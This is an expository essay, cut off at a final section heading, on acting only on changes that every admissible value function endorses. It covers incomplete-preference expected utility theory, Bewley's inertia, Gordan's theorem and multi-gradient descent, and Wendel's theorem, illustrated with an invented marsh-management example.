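# Acting only on improvements that every admissible value function endorses

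## The unanimity rule and the set of candidates

In decision theory, a value function gives each outcome a number. A gamble's value is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher average. Doubling every number or adding ten to each changes no choices, so the scale is arbitrary. Often nobody knows which value function is right, though textbook problems usually assume the agent does. Under the unanimity rule, the agent can still act. It keeps every value function it has not ruled out, and departs from the existing course of events only when none of them ranks the departure as worse.

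The admissible set is the collection of value functions that remain in play, and each member is a candidate. The default is what happens if the agent does not act. An action is licensed if no candidate ranks it below the default and at least one ranks it above, and all such actions together form the licensed set. In symbols, with $V$ for the admissible set, $d$ for the default and $E_a[v]$ for the expected value of action $a$ under candidate $v$, the agent may take $a$ when

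$$E_a[v] \ge E_d[v] \text{ for every } v \in V, \quad \text{and} \quad E_a[v] > E_d[v] \text{ for at least one } v \in V.$$

The same test applies to any two options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good according to every candidate and better according to at least one, so a licensed action is one that dominates the default. The unanimity ranking is usually incomplete, because it leaves two options unranked whenever candidates disagree about which is better.

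### Why keep more than one candidate

The simplest reason to consider several value functions is that one may be right, but the agent cannot tell which. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) gives the example of a social planner who can only partly identify what individuals prefer. A similar problem arises in machine learning. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it, inverse reinforcement learning treats a person's behaviour as a roughly successful attempt to maximise some reward, and tries to infer the reward function from that behaviour. Without further assumptions, more than one reward function fits.

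The set may also contain several functions because the agent has to act for several people, and each function may be exactly right for one of them. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, gives the examples of environmental policy and healthcare, where economists commonly rank alternatives by whether anyone loses.

Finally, the values themselves may be incomplete. A person could know everything about what she cares about and still have no answer to whether one career would be better for her than another. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the first systematic treatment of the subject, the mathematician Robert Aumann called the demand that every pair of options be comparable "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

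Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, built a more ambitious case for incompleteness out of population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. He drew on impossibility results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest of them uses four conditions, all with other things equal:

- **Quality.** Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
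- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone in a population better off, and adding further people with positive welfare, does not make it worse.
- **Inequality aversion.** If a happy group is joined to a large enough group of worse-off people, then an equal population of the same total size, at any chosen level between the two, is at least as good as the mixed one.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** Of two populations of the same size, a perfectly equal one in which every person is better off than every person in the other is the better.

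Each condition sounds mild, but no complete ranking can satisfy them all. Let A be the very happy population from the quality condition. In A+, the members of A are happier still, and there is also a huge crowd of people whose lives are barely worth living. By dominance addition, A+ is no worse than A. If the crowd is big enough, then by inequality aversion A+ is no better than a population B whose members all have the same welfare, just above the crowd's. Raising everyone in B very slightly gives Z, which is better than B by egalitarian dominance. In a complete ranking, Z is therefore better than A. But everyone in Z still has very low positive welfare, so by the quality condition A is at least as good as Z, which is a contradiction.

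The usual response is to give up one of the conditions. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build that choice into systems that allocate medical resources or assess criminal risk, because there is so little agreement about which condition to give up. He proposed that the objective should represent the uncertainty, either as a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked or as probabilities over complete rankings.

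He also proved that a ranking with gaps must leave at least two links of the loop undecided. If only one were undecided, the remaining links would chain together and settle it. In terms of candidates, each one is a complete ranking, so each must violate at least one link. If they all violated the same link, they would be unanimous against that condition, and the resulting ranking would violate it too. A gap appears only if different candidates violate different links. Similarly, for probabilities, every complete ranking violates at least one of the $n$ links, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and some link has a probability of at least $1/n$ of being violated. For the loop above, that is one in four.

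It is less clear that any of this shows values to be incomplete. Someone who is merely unsure which of the four conditions is false is ignorant, and there could still be a right answer (Eckersley's version with probabilities allows for one). At the moment of choice, the unanimity rule gives the same verdict whether the person is ignorant or the values are incomplete. Evidence could later remove a candidate if the person is ignorant, but not if the values are incomplete, because then there is no right answer to discover.

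An agent also needs a way to decide what to do when it meets a gap. Eckersley lists several options, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, looking harder for a clearly better action, treating the options as equally good and doing research to break the tie. He considered none of them ideal. Under the unanimity rule, the agent always does nothing at a gap. Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would not disempower others unless those others threatened a wide range of objectives. He did not prove this, and the unanimity rule does not depend on it.

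### Three candidates and five options

In a made-up case, a trust owns a marsh, and the default is to leave it alone. The trustees have three candidate value functions. Each is a complete view of how good an outcome is, but one leans towards visitors, one towards local jobs and one towards wildlife. The table shows expected values minus the value of the default. The last column is for a fourth candidate, which leans towards grazing and which the trustees have not thought of yet.

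| Option | Visitors | Jobs | Wildlife | Grazing (added later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long raised path | +4 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Short raised path | +3 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Reed cutting | +1 | +5 | +1 | −2 |
| Visitor centre | +9 | +6 | −1 | +3 |
| Closed lagoon | 0 | +2 | +3 | −1 |

With three candidates, four of the five options are licensed. The lagoon passes because two candidates rank it above the default and the third, which scores it zero, ranks it equal to the default. The visitor centre fails because of its −1 in the wildlife column. Its +9 and +6 in the other columns can't be weighed against this, because the columns have no common scale. Multiplying the wildlife column by a thousand would turn the −1 into −1,000 without changing any ranking in that column.

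Now add the grazing candidate. Reed cutting and the lagoon drop out, and only the two paths remain.

Adding a candidate to the list can license a new action only if every earlier candidate ranked that action exactly level with the default. The rule requires that no candidate rank the action below the default and that at least one rank it above. A longer list can only make the first requirement harder to meet, but it can make the second easier. For example, repainting the gates might become licensed when the first candidate that gives weight to gates is added. Under either of two neighbouring rules, "at least as good for all" and "strictly better for all", adding candidates can only shrink the licensed set or leave it unchanged.

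Beating the default, being undominated, and being best for every candidate are different properties, as the first three columns of the table show. The short path is licensed, although the long path dominates it. The visitor centre is not licensed, but no option dominates it. No option is best for every candidate, since the visitor centre ranks first in two columns and the lagoon ranks first in the third. An option that was best for every candidate would be undominated, and it would also be licensed unless it tied with the default for all of them, but such options are rare when candidates differ much.

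The difference between undominated and licensed options matters more as candidates accumulate. Once the grazing candidate is added, the long path no longer dominates the short one, because grazing ranks the short path higher. All five options are now undominated, but only two are licensed. An agent who felt free to take any undominated option could therefore build the visitor centre. Such an agent would gain options as candidates disagree more, while an agent under the unanimity rule loses them.

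### What remains without completeness

The unanimity ranking can also be derived from the standard axioms for choice under risk, which go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their theory requires a ranking of gambles to be complete, continuous and transitive, so that if $p$ is at least as good as $q$ and $q$ as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$. The ranking must also satisfy independence, meaning that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion never changes their order. A ranking that meets all four requirements orders gambles by the expected value of a single function.

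Aumann dropped completeness. He found that a single function can still respect every preference the agent has, but such a function also puts an order on pairs that the agent left unranked, so the gaps are lost. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, recovered them by using a set of functions. Write $p \succsim q$ for "$p$ is at least as good as $q$". If the relation is transitive, counts every gamble as at least as good as itself, and satisfies independence and a suitable continuity condition, then there is a set $U$ of value functions such that

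$$p \succsim q \iff E_p[u] \ge E_q[u] \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

Without completeness, then, what is left of expected utility theory is unanimity.

The proof uses the geometry of differences between gambles. Independence means that only these differences matter, and that adding or rescaling favourable differences gives another favourable difference. The favourable differences therefore form a convex cone, a wedge with its tip at "no change". Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary, so it is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it. Each half-space consists of the changes that do not reduce expected value under a particular value function, and these functions make up $U$.

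How strong a continuity condition the theorem needs depends on the set of outcomes. Dubra and colleagues assumed that the outcomes form a compact metric space (one with a notion of distance, in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space) and that the relation is closed, meaning that if $p_n \succsim q_n$ for every $n$ and the two sequences of gambles converge to $p$ and $q$, then $p \succsim q$. With finitely many outcomes, a weaker condition is enough: if mixing $x$ into $y$ gives something better than $z$ for every positive share of $x$, then $y$ itself must be at least as good as $z$. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, showed that this weaker condition is not enough in Dubra and colleagues' setting when there are infinitely many outcomes. For gambles with finitely many possible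 results, Leonetti proved the theorem for countable sets of outcomes, under a sequential form of continuity, and showed that it fails for uncountable ones. The marsh problem is small enough that these difficulties don't arise.

The unanimity rule conflicts with a different continuity condition. Many people would say that if $x$ is strictly better than $y$, then it should stay better when mixed with a small enough chance of any other outcome. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, proved that this condition and the weaker one above, together with independence and at least one strict preference, force the ranking to be complete. The closed lagoon violates the new condition. It ties with the default on the visitors column, so mixing in even a one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome that scores below the default there makes its expected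 value in that column negative, and the rule no longer licenses it. Anyone who wants both gaps in the ranking and the weaker, closed kind of continuity must accept knife-edge cases like this.

### Mixtures of candidates remove nothing

Different sets of functions can represent the same ranking. In Leonetti's statement of the theorem, any two such sets must generate the same closed convex cone, up to the addition of constants. Adding a candidate that is a positive mixture of others in the set doesn't change the ranking.

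The reason takes one line. Suppose $w = \lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k + c$, where no weight $\lambda_i$ is negative and at least one is positive. Then

$$E_a[w] - E_d[w] = \sum_i \lambda_i \left( E_a[v_i] - E_d[v_i] \right).$$

If no term on the right is negative, the sum is not negative either, so $w$ can never rule out an action that all the $v_i$ allow. It also can't make any new action permissible, because the sum is positive only if some $v_i$ already ranks the action above the default.

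In the marsh, a trustee might suggest a compromise candidate, half visitors and half wildlife. Its column would read +3, +2, +1, +4 and +1.5. It ranks the visitor centre well above the default, but the wildlife candidate is still in the set and still blocks the centre. Adding the compromise therefore leaves the licensed set unchanged. The grazing candidate, by contrast, cannot be a positive mixture of the visitors, jobs and wildlife candidates, because it ranks reed cutting below the default and all three of them rank it above.

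So only the extreme candidates matter, the ones that are not mixtures of the others. The number of candidates is a poor guide to how restrictive a set is, because one new extreme candidate may halve the agent's options, while adding a thousand mixtures of existing candidates doesn't reduce them at all.

It also follows that a licensed action does at least as well as the default under every way of weighting the candidates. An agent need not decide how probable each candidate is, or how much each person counts, to know that much. (Harsanyi's theorem runs roughly in the other direction, from agreement to weights.)

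### Bewley's rule

The theorem gives a ranking with gaps and does not settle how to choose between options it leaves unranked. The economist Truman Bewley proposed an answer in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), which had circulated since 1986. The paper builds on Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley's agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, so the candidates are beliefs rather than values, but the structure is the same. One gamble is better than another if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. Bewley added to this an assumption he called inertia, under which the agent stays with the status quo unless an alternative is better in that sense.

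Bewley's rule is slightly stricter than the unanimity rule, since it requires a strict gain for every member. Applied to the marsh with its first three candidates, it would exclude the lagoon but permit both paths and reed cutting. If the agent also avoided any option that was worse than the same alternative for every candidate, it would choose between the long path and reed cutting, but Bewley's theory does not predict which.

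He used the rule to explain why people who disagree rarely bet with each other. Suppose one person puts the chance of rain between 30% and 50%, and another puts it between 40% and 70%. No bet on rain is a sure improvement for both of them. They would bet only if the lowest probability in one range exceeded the highest in the other.

Inertia also resolves an old worry about incomplete preferences. An agent that chose haphazardly among unranked options might pay a small fee to swap A for B, then swap B for C and C for A, and end up with A and less money. If every swap has to be a gain under every distribution, no chain of swaps can leave the agent with its original option and less money.

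Bewley called inertia an extra assumption consistent with rationality, without claiming that reason requires it. He saw that it depends heavily on the choice of status quo. It is not obvious what the status quo would be for someone who plans a whole life in advance, and he granted that it would be "equally rational" to choose a plan that was merely incomparable to the status quo.

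## Directions that improve every candidate at once

The trustees of the marsh had five finished projects to choose from, but many decisions are more gradual. The trustees could also lengthen the visiting season by a week or raise the water by a centimetre, check the results, and adjust again. For changes this small, we can use calculus to find whether any step raises every candidate's value, and how fast all the values can rise together.

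### Gradients and the cone of licensed directions

Describe the situation by $n$ numbers, one for each thing the agent can adjust, and suppose that each candidate's value varies smoothly with them. A candidate's gradient is the list of its rates of change, one per number. In the marsh, with invented figures again:

| Candidate | Per extra week of season | Per extra centimetre of water |
|---|---|---|
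| Visitors | +2 | +1 |
| Jobs | +3 | −1 |
| Wildlife | −1 | +2 |

The gradient of the wildlife candidate is therefore (−1, 2). A gradient points in the direction in which the value rises fastest, and its length is the rate of rise in that direction. The change in value from any small step is roughly the inner product of the gradient and the step, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, adding one week and one centimetre changes the wildlife value by −1 + 2 = +1.

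The inner product of the step and the gradient is positive when the angle between them is acute and negative when it is obtuse. So exactly half of all directions, those on the side its gradient points to, raise a given candidate's value. The directions that raise every candidate's value are those in all of these halves, and they form a convex cone, like the cone of favourable differences between gambles.

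In the marsh, a step raises the jobs value if it adds less than three centimetres of water per extra week, and the wildlife value if it adds more than half a centimetre per extra week. The steps that raise both form a wedge of 45 degrees, an eighth of all directions, if a week and a centimetre have the same length on the diagram. The visitors candidate doesn't narrow the wedge, because its gradient is the sum of the other two, so any step that raises both of their values also raises the visitors value.

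Along a direction on the edge of the cone, some candidate's value stays level to a first approximation, and whether it rises or falls depends on how the value function curves. Only directions strictly inside the cone are sure to improve every candidate's value for short steps.

In *Global Analysis and Economics*, the mathematician Stephen Smale (1975) studied the same cone by considering people who keep making small trades, each of which leaves everyone better off. He pointed out that such a path can never return to its starting point, for the same reason that Bewley's inertia rules out losing cycles. A step that lies inside the cone at one point also lies inside it at all nearby points, so the agent need not change course at every instant.

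### Gordan's alternative

Sometimes the halves have no overlap. A theorem that Paul Gordan published in 1873 describes exactly when this happens. For any finite list of gradients $g_1, \dots, g_N$, exactly one of these two statements is true:

- There is a step $s$ with $g_i \cdot s > 0$ for every $i$.
- There are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, not all zero, with $\lambda_1 g_1 + \dots + \lambda_N g_N = 0$.

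The statements can't both be true. If they were, the inner product of $s$ with the weighted sum would be zero, because the sum is zero. But the inner product also equals $\sum_i \lambda_i (g_i \cdot s)$, which would be positive because no term is negative and at least one is positive.

Showing that one of them must be true takes a little geometry. Consider all the weighted averages of the gradients, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. They fill the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the tips of all the arrows. Let $m$ be the point of the hull nearest to the origin. If $m$ is the origin itself, its weights are the ones the second statement asks for. Otherwise $m$ is a common improving direction. To see this, move from $m$ a small fraction $t$ of the way towards the tip of some $g_i$. The new point is still in the hull, so it can't be nearer to the origin than $m$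 is:

$$|m + t(g_i - m)|^2 \ge |m|^2.$$

Expanding the left side, cancelling $|m|^2$ and dividing by $t$ leaves $2\,m \cdot (g_i - m) + t\,|g_i - m|^2 \ge 0$. As $t$ shrinks to zero, this becomes $m \cdot g_i \ge |m|^2$, which is positive. This holds for every $i$, so a small enough step along $m$ raises every candidate's value.

Weights that satisfy the second statement prove that no direction improves every candidate. Suppose the grazing candidate has the gradient (−1, −3), because visitors disturb the cattle and high water floods the pasture. Then the jobs gradient plus twice the wildlife gradient plus the grazing gradient is (0, 0). This sum takes a few seconds to check, and it removes the need to search through the directions.

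Candidates can have no improving direction in common even when every pair of them does. Any two of jobs, wildlife and grazing share improving directions, but all three together share none. By Carathéodory's theorem, a certificate in $n$ dimensions never needs positive weights on more than $n+1$ candidates. So with two things to adjust, if a list of candidates rules out every direction, at most three of them are enough to do so, however long the list.

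Gordan's theorem concerns steps that raise every value, while the unanimity rule requires only that no value fall and at least one rise. Grinberg's *Elementary derivations of some results of linear optimization* (2017) proves Gordan's theorem without mathematical analysis, along with a related result, Stiemke's theorem, which fits the rule's wording. By Stiemke's theorem, some step has a positive inner product with at least one gradient and a negative inner product with none, unless the gradients sum to zero under strictly positive weights. Suppose two gradients are exact opposites and a third is at right angles to both. No step has a positive inner product with all three, but a step along the third meets Stiemke's condition. To a first approximation that step leaves the first two values unchanged, so whether the rule permits it depends on the curvature of those two value functions.

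### Pareto-stationary points

A point is Pareto-stationary if the second of Gordan's statements holds there, so that no common improving direction exists. (Smale called the set of such points the critical Pareto set.) With one candidate, this is the usual condition that the gradient is zero. With two, the gradients must point in exactly opposite directions, unless one of them is zero (Lovison, 2010, *Singular Continuation*). *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs* (Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri, 2014) illustrates a quick visual test for the plane. If all the gradients, drawn as arrows from the same point, lie strictly on one side of some line through it, the point is not Pareto-stationary.

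Every undominated situation is Pareto-stationary if the agent can adjust it in any direction, because a common improving direction would lead to a situation that dominates it. The converse can fail, since a Pareto-stationary situation may still be dominated. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the standard sufficient condition for the converse, which they trace to a 1980 paper by Mukai. Stated for values to raise instead of costs to lower, it requires every value function to be concave, meaning that marginal returns never increase along any line. Then no change of any size from a stationary point can raise every value. If the functions are strictly concave, the point is also undominated.

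### The best guaranteed rate

The point $m$ that settled Gordan's alternative also measures how much room the agent has. Suppose the agent takes a step of length 1 and cares about the candidate whose value rises least. Whenever a common improving direction exists, the best it can achieve is the distance from the origin to the hull:

$$\max_{|s|=1}\ \min_i\ g_i \cdot s \;=\; |m|.$$

A unit step along $m$ gains at least $|m|$ under every candidate, since $m \cdot g_i \ge |m|^2$ for every $i$, and dividing by the length of $m$ gives $|m|$. No other direction has a larger minimum gain. For any unit step $s$, the smallest gain can't exceed a weighted average of the gains, and with the weights that produce $m$, that average is $m \cdot s$, which is at most $|m|$.

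In the marsh without the grazing candidate, the nearest point is (0.6, 0.8), at distance 1. It puts 40% of the weight on jobs, 60% on wildlife and none on visitors. A unit step in this direction raises the jobs and wildlife values by 1 each and the visitors value by 2. A unit step that adds equal numbers of weeks and centimetres would raise the visitors value by about 2.1 and the jobs value by about 1.4, but the wildlife value by only about 0.7.

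However, $m$ depends on the candidates' arbitrary scales. Doubling all the wildlife numbers leaves the cone unchanged but turns the best direction from (0.6, 0.8) to an equal mix of weeks and centimetres. In the old units, the wildlife gain falls from 1 to 0.7. Inflating a candidate's numbers therefore reduces its gain in the original units, because the method raises whichever gain is numerically smallest. The direction also depends on how many centimetres of water are treated as the same distance as one week of season.

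One way to remove the first kind of arbitrariness is to scale every gradient to length 1. Each candidate's gain is then a share of the fastest rise that a step of the same length could give it. By this measure, the best direction in the marsh gives jobs and wildlife about 38% each of their fastest rise, and visitors 92%. But this scaling is still a convention for comparing candidates, and the unanimity rule doesn't support it. The rule supports only the cone, so choosing any single direction from inside it, including $m$, requires a further assumption.

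### Algorithms that follow the direction

Engineers and computer scientists usually minimise several costs at once, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, extended the ordinary method of steepest descent to this case. In terms of values, their method chooses the step $s$ that maximises

$$\min_i\ g_i \cdot s \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}|s|^2.$$

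The first part rewards raising the smallest gain among the objectives, and the second penalises long steps. The solution is $m$, or no step at a stationary point. Fliege and Svaiter emphasise that the user supplies neither weights for the objectives nor an order of importance, but the units used for each objective still affect the path, as they do in the marsh.

The direction doesn't determine the step size. In *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*, Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018) analyse a version of the algorithm that first tries the full step, then keeps halving it until every objective improves by at least a fixed fraction of what its gradient predicts. They proved that the halving always stops. After $k$ steps, the smallest $|m|$ so far is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{k}$, the same rate as for a single objective, so halving the bound takes four times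 as many steps. If the value functions are concave, progress is faster in a suitable sense, but that result assumes that the path converges to a single point.

Jean-Antoine Désidéri came to the method through the design of engineering systems, where several disciplines each have their own criterion. His 2009 report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, describes a cooperative phase in which all the criteria improve. Once the design reaches the Pareto set, the designers may stop or begin a competitive phase, which treats the disciplines as players in a game. An agent under the unanimity rule would have to stop there. In *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (2012), Désidéri proved that the cooperative phase converges to a Pareto-stationary point.

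With many candidates, finding $m$ is a small optimisation problem, which *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling* (2025) solves with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. The algorithm starts from any mixture of the gradients, finds the candidate whose value would rise least if the agent followed that mixture, shifts some weight to that candidate's gradient, and repeats. If any common improving direction is enough, *A New Linear Programming Approach and a New Backtracking Strategy* (2024) describes a simpler linear program that finds one.

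The agent doesn't have to use $m$, either. Hu and colleagues proved that an algorithm reaches stationarity at the same $1/\sqrt{k}$ rate, with a suitable step size, if each step follows any weighted average of the gradients that has no negative inner product with any of them. The agent can find such a direction, up to its length, by taking a favoured average and moving it to the nearest point of the cone. For example, following the jobs gradient (3, −1) would lower the wildlife value at a rate of 5. The nearest point of the cone is (2, 1), which raises the jobs value at a rate of 5 and leaves the wildlife value unchanged to first order.

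All this assumes that the agent knows the gradients. If it estimates them from samples, the weights depend on the same noisy estimates, so the combined direction can be biased even when each gradient estimate is right on average. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) reports this bias.

### Equally correlated candidates

How quickly does the guaranteed rate fall as the list of candidates grows? One case has an exact answer. Suppose there are $N$ gradients, all of length 1, and every pair has the same inner product $r$. For unit arrows, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so $r = 1$ means that they coincide and $r = 0$ that they are at right angles. No gradient differs from the others in any relevant way, so the nearest point of the hull is their plain average. In its squared length, there are $N$ products of a gradient with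 itself, each equal to 1, and $N(N-1)$ products of different gradients, each equal to $r$. Dividing by $N^2$ and taking the root gives

$$|m| = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\,r}{N}}.$$

| Number of candidates | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.05$ | $r = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

With unrelated gradients, the rate falls towards zero as one over the square root of the number of candidates. With even a little shared direction it levels off at $\sqrt{r}$. At $r = 0.25$, the ten-thousandth candidate costs the agent practically nothing. So the length of the list matters much less than whether the candidates have something in common. The square root also helps, since a correlation of only 0.05 preserves more than a fifth of the fastest possible rise for everyone. (Random candidates don't have equal inner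 products, and for them the number of dimensions matters too.)

As $r$ drops below zero, the rate keeps falling and reaches zero at $r = -1/(N-1)$, the lowest common inner product that $N$ unit arrows can have. For two candidates this means exactly opposite gradients, and for three it means gradients 120 degrees apart. But for a hundred candidates it is $-1/99$, an angle of about 90.6 degrees between every pair, so value functions that are almost unrelated to one another can together leave no direction that improves them all.

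This stalemate is also fragile. If the agent can discard any one of the hundred candidates, the remaining 99 again share an improving direction, with a slow but guaranteed rate of $1/99$. Nobody could have singled out the discarded candidate beforehand as the cause, because all hundred contribute equally to the stalemate.

### How many points have no common improving direction

Smale studied the set of all stationary points and concluded that, with $k$ smooth objectives and at least $k$ dimensions, this set generically has dimension at most $k-1$. The stationary points then lie on a curve for two objectives and on a surface for three.

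At a stationary point, the weighted gradients sum to zero, which gives $n$ equations, one for each adjustable number. The unknowns are the point's $n$ coordinates and $k-1$ of the $k$ weights, since the weights add up to 1 and the last one is determined by the others. There are $k-1$ more unknowns than equations, so the solutions typically form a set of dimension $k-1$.

Smale illustrated this with two people choosing a point in a plane. Each has a favourite point and values every point at minus the square of its distance from that favourite, so each person's gradient points towards their favourite. Off the segment between the two favourites, both people gain from a move towards the nearest point on it. On the segment, the gradients point in opposite directions or, at an endpoint, one is zero, so the stationary points are exactly the segment. This would still be true in a thousand dimensions.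 For three people with favourites at the corners of a triangle, the stationary points are the triangle and its interior.

"Generically" means that the result holds for almost all choices of smooth functions, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change to the functions can remove any exception. *On the hierarchical structure of Pareto critical sets* (2018) gives an exception with two quadratic functions of two variables, for which the stationary points, taken together with their weights, form three smooth curves that cross at a point. Smale warned that parts of his paper were tentative, and he hadn't checked every axiom. Lovison reports a version of the theorem that has since been proved, for smooth functions on a compact space with at least as many dimensions as objectives.

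Economists had a related result for exchange. If people's preferences are suitably convex and everyone wants more of every good, then the undominated ways to divide a fixed stock of goods among $m$ people form a set with the shape of an $(m-1)$-dimensional simplex, which generalises the triangle. Smale credits this result to Truman Bewley, who also proposed the inertia rule.

The dimension result is encouraging for an agent with few candidates and many things to adjust. With three candidates and a thousand adjustable numbers, the stationary points generically make up at most a two-dimensional surface. A starting point picked at random would almost surely not lie on that surface, so the unanimity rule would permit some small step from it. Only extreme candidates count towards $k$.

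However, real situations are rarely picked at random. People who have already made every trade that suits them both, or engineers who have tuned a design for years, will have moved towards the stationary set. The guaranteed rate varies continuously and is zero on the set, so close to it the agent may be free to improve things only very slowly. In Smale's plane, the rate is exactly twice the distance to the segment. The bound also stops helping if the candidates outnumber the dimensions, because the stationary set can then have the full dimension of the space, as Lovison notes. For example, with four favourite points at the corners of a square, every point inside the square is stationary.

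### Small steps and large ones

Expected value is linear in the probabilities of a gamble, so a favourable change to those probabilities stays favourable at twice the size. When the agent changes the situation itself, the value functions are usually nonlinear, so a gradient describes them only near the current situation.

How far a local improvement can be trusted depends on the curvature. Suppose that no candidate's gradient changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. After a step of length $t$ along $m$, each candidate's value has risen by at least

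$$t\,|m| - \tfrac{1}{2} L t^2.$$

This is positive when $t$ is less than $2|m|/L$, and it reaches its maximum of $|m|^2/(2L)$ at $t = |m|/L$. The agent's guaranteed gain in one step is therefore proportional to the square of the rate. For a hundred unit gradients and $L = 1$, the guaranteed gain is about 0.13 when $r = 0.25$ but only 0.005 when $r = 0$. That is a factor of nearly 26, although the rates differ only by a factor of five.

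In Smale's example, if the two favourites are ten units apart and the starting point is three units directly above the midpoint of the segment between them, both people gain by moving straight down towards the segment. They gain most if they stop after three units, when they reach it. After six units, both are back to the value they started with, and going any further leaves both worse off than at the start, even though they agreed completely on the direction when they set out.

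An agent can safely move far from its starting point if it rechecks the gradients along the way. If every small step raises every candidate's value, every candidate rates the end of the path above the start. But where the path ends is partly arbitrary. From most starting points in the plane, jointly improving paths lead to many different places on the segment, some nearer to one person's favourite and some nearer to the other's, and both people gain on any of these paths.

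The opposite mistake is to treat a stationary point as proof that nothing better exists. Smale describes an exchange economy without the usual convexity assumption, in which a sequence of small trades can end at a point where a single large trade would still make everyone better off. As Lovison says, no test based on derivatives at a point can distinguish such local optima from global ones. In the marsh, rebuilding the main sluice might mean draining the site for a season, and every half-finished stage might be worse than the default under every candidate. The finished sluice could still dominate the default, and the trustees would have to compare the two outcomes directly to find out.

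## How agreement shrinks as candidates are added

The candidates in the last section were all equally correlated, which is unusual. For a less regular list, we can ask whether any direction improves every candidate's value, and how likely a random action is to do so. Such a direction may be certain to exist even though a random search would almost never find it.

### Wendel's theorem

Suppose that $N$ candidates have random gradients in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is again the number of things the agent can adjust. In 1962 the mathematician J. G. Wendel found the exact probability that they share an improving direction:

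$$P(N,d) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Here $\binom{N-1}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $N-1$. The theorem needs two assumptions, stated in a general form in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (Kabluchko and Tarasov, 2026). The first is symmetry, which means that reversing any of the gradients leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so a candidate is as likely as its exact opposite. The second is general position, which means that any $d$ of the gradients are linearly independent with probability 1. In three dimensions, for example, no three may lie in one plane. The gradients don't have to be statistically independent or spread evenly over all directions.

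*From Bocce to Positivity* (Morrison, 2013) gives a proof that uses only counting. Each gradient lies on a line and, by symmetry, is equally likely to point either way along it, so a given set of $N$ lines has $2^N$ equally likely combinations of directions. A boundary at right angles to each line separates the steps that raise that candidate's value from those that lower it. The $N$ boundaries cut the space into regions, and the steps in each region raise every candidate's value for exactly one combination of directions. The probability that some step raises every candidate's value is therefore the number of regions divided by $2^N$.

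In the plane, $N$ boundaries through the origin make $2N$ regions, and the probability that $N$ random candidates share an improving direction is $N/2^{N-1}$. With two things to adjust, three candidates therefore share one with probability 3/4, though the jobs, wildlife and grazing candidates in the marsh example did not. With eight candidates, the probability is 1/16.

For higher dimensions, add the boundaries one at a time. A new boundary splits every region it passes through into two. The old boundaries cut the new one, which has one dimension fewer, into pieces, and each piece splits one region. If $r(N,d)$ is the number of regions, this gives

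$$r(N,d) = r(N-1,d) + r(N-1,d-1).$$

The solution is twice the sum in Wendel's formula. Ludwig Schläfli had found it by 1852, more than a century before Wendel used it.

Hug and Schneider (2021) point out in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* that $P(N,d)$ is also the probability that $N-1$ fair coins show fewer than $d$ heads. In Morrison's version, which is easier to picture, the list of candidates stays fixed and the agent gets one more thing to adjust at a time, with each new rate of change random and equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of things the agent needs for a common improving direction to exist has the same distribution as one plus the number of heads in $N-1$ tosses. For 40 candidates, the average is 20.5.

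With ten things to adjust, the probabilities are:

| Candidates | Chance of a common improving direction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

The probability is exactly one half at $N = 2d$, because $2d-1$ coins are as likely to show fewer than $d$ heads as fewer than $d$ tails. The drop around this point is sharper in higher dimensions. With 25 candidates and ten things to adjust, the probability is 15%, but with 250 candidates and 100 things to adjust, it is below 0.1%, even though the ratio is the same. Hug and Schneider prove that if the ratio of candidates to dimensions tends to a limit below 2, the probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as the dimension grows, and if the limit is above 2, it approaches 0, also exponentially fast. The drop occurs over a range of candidates proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 things to adjust,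 the probability falls from 92% at 19,800 candidates to 8% at 20,200.

### Candidates that lean the same way

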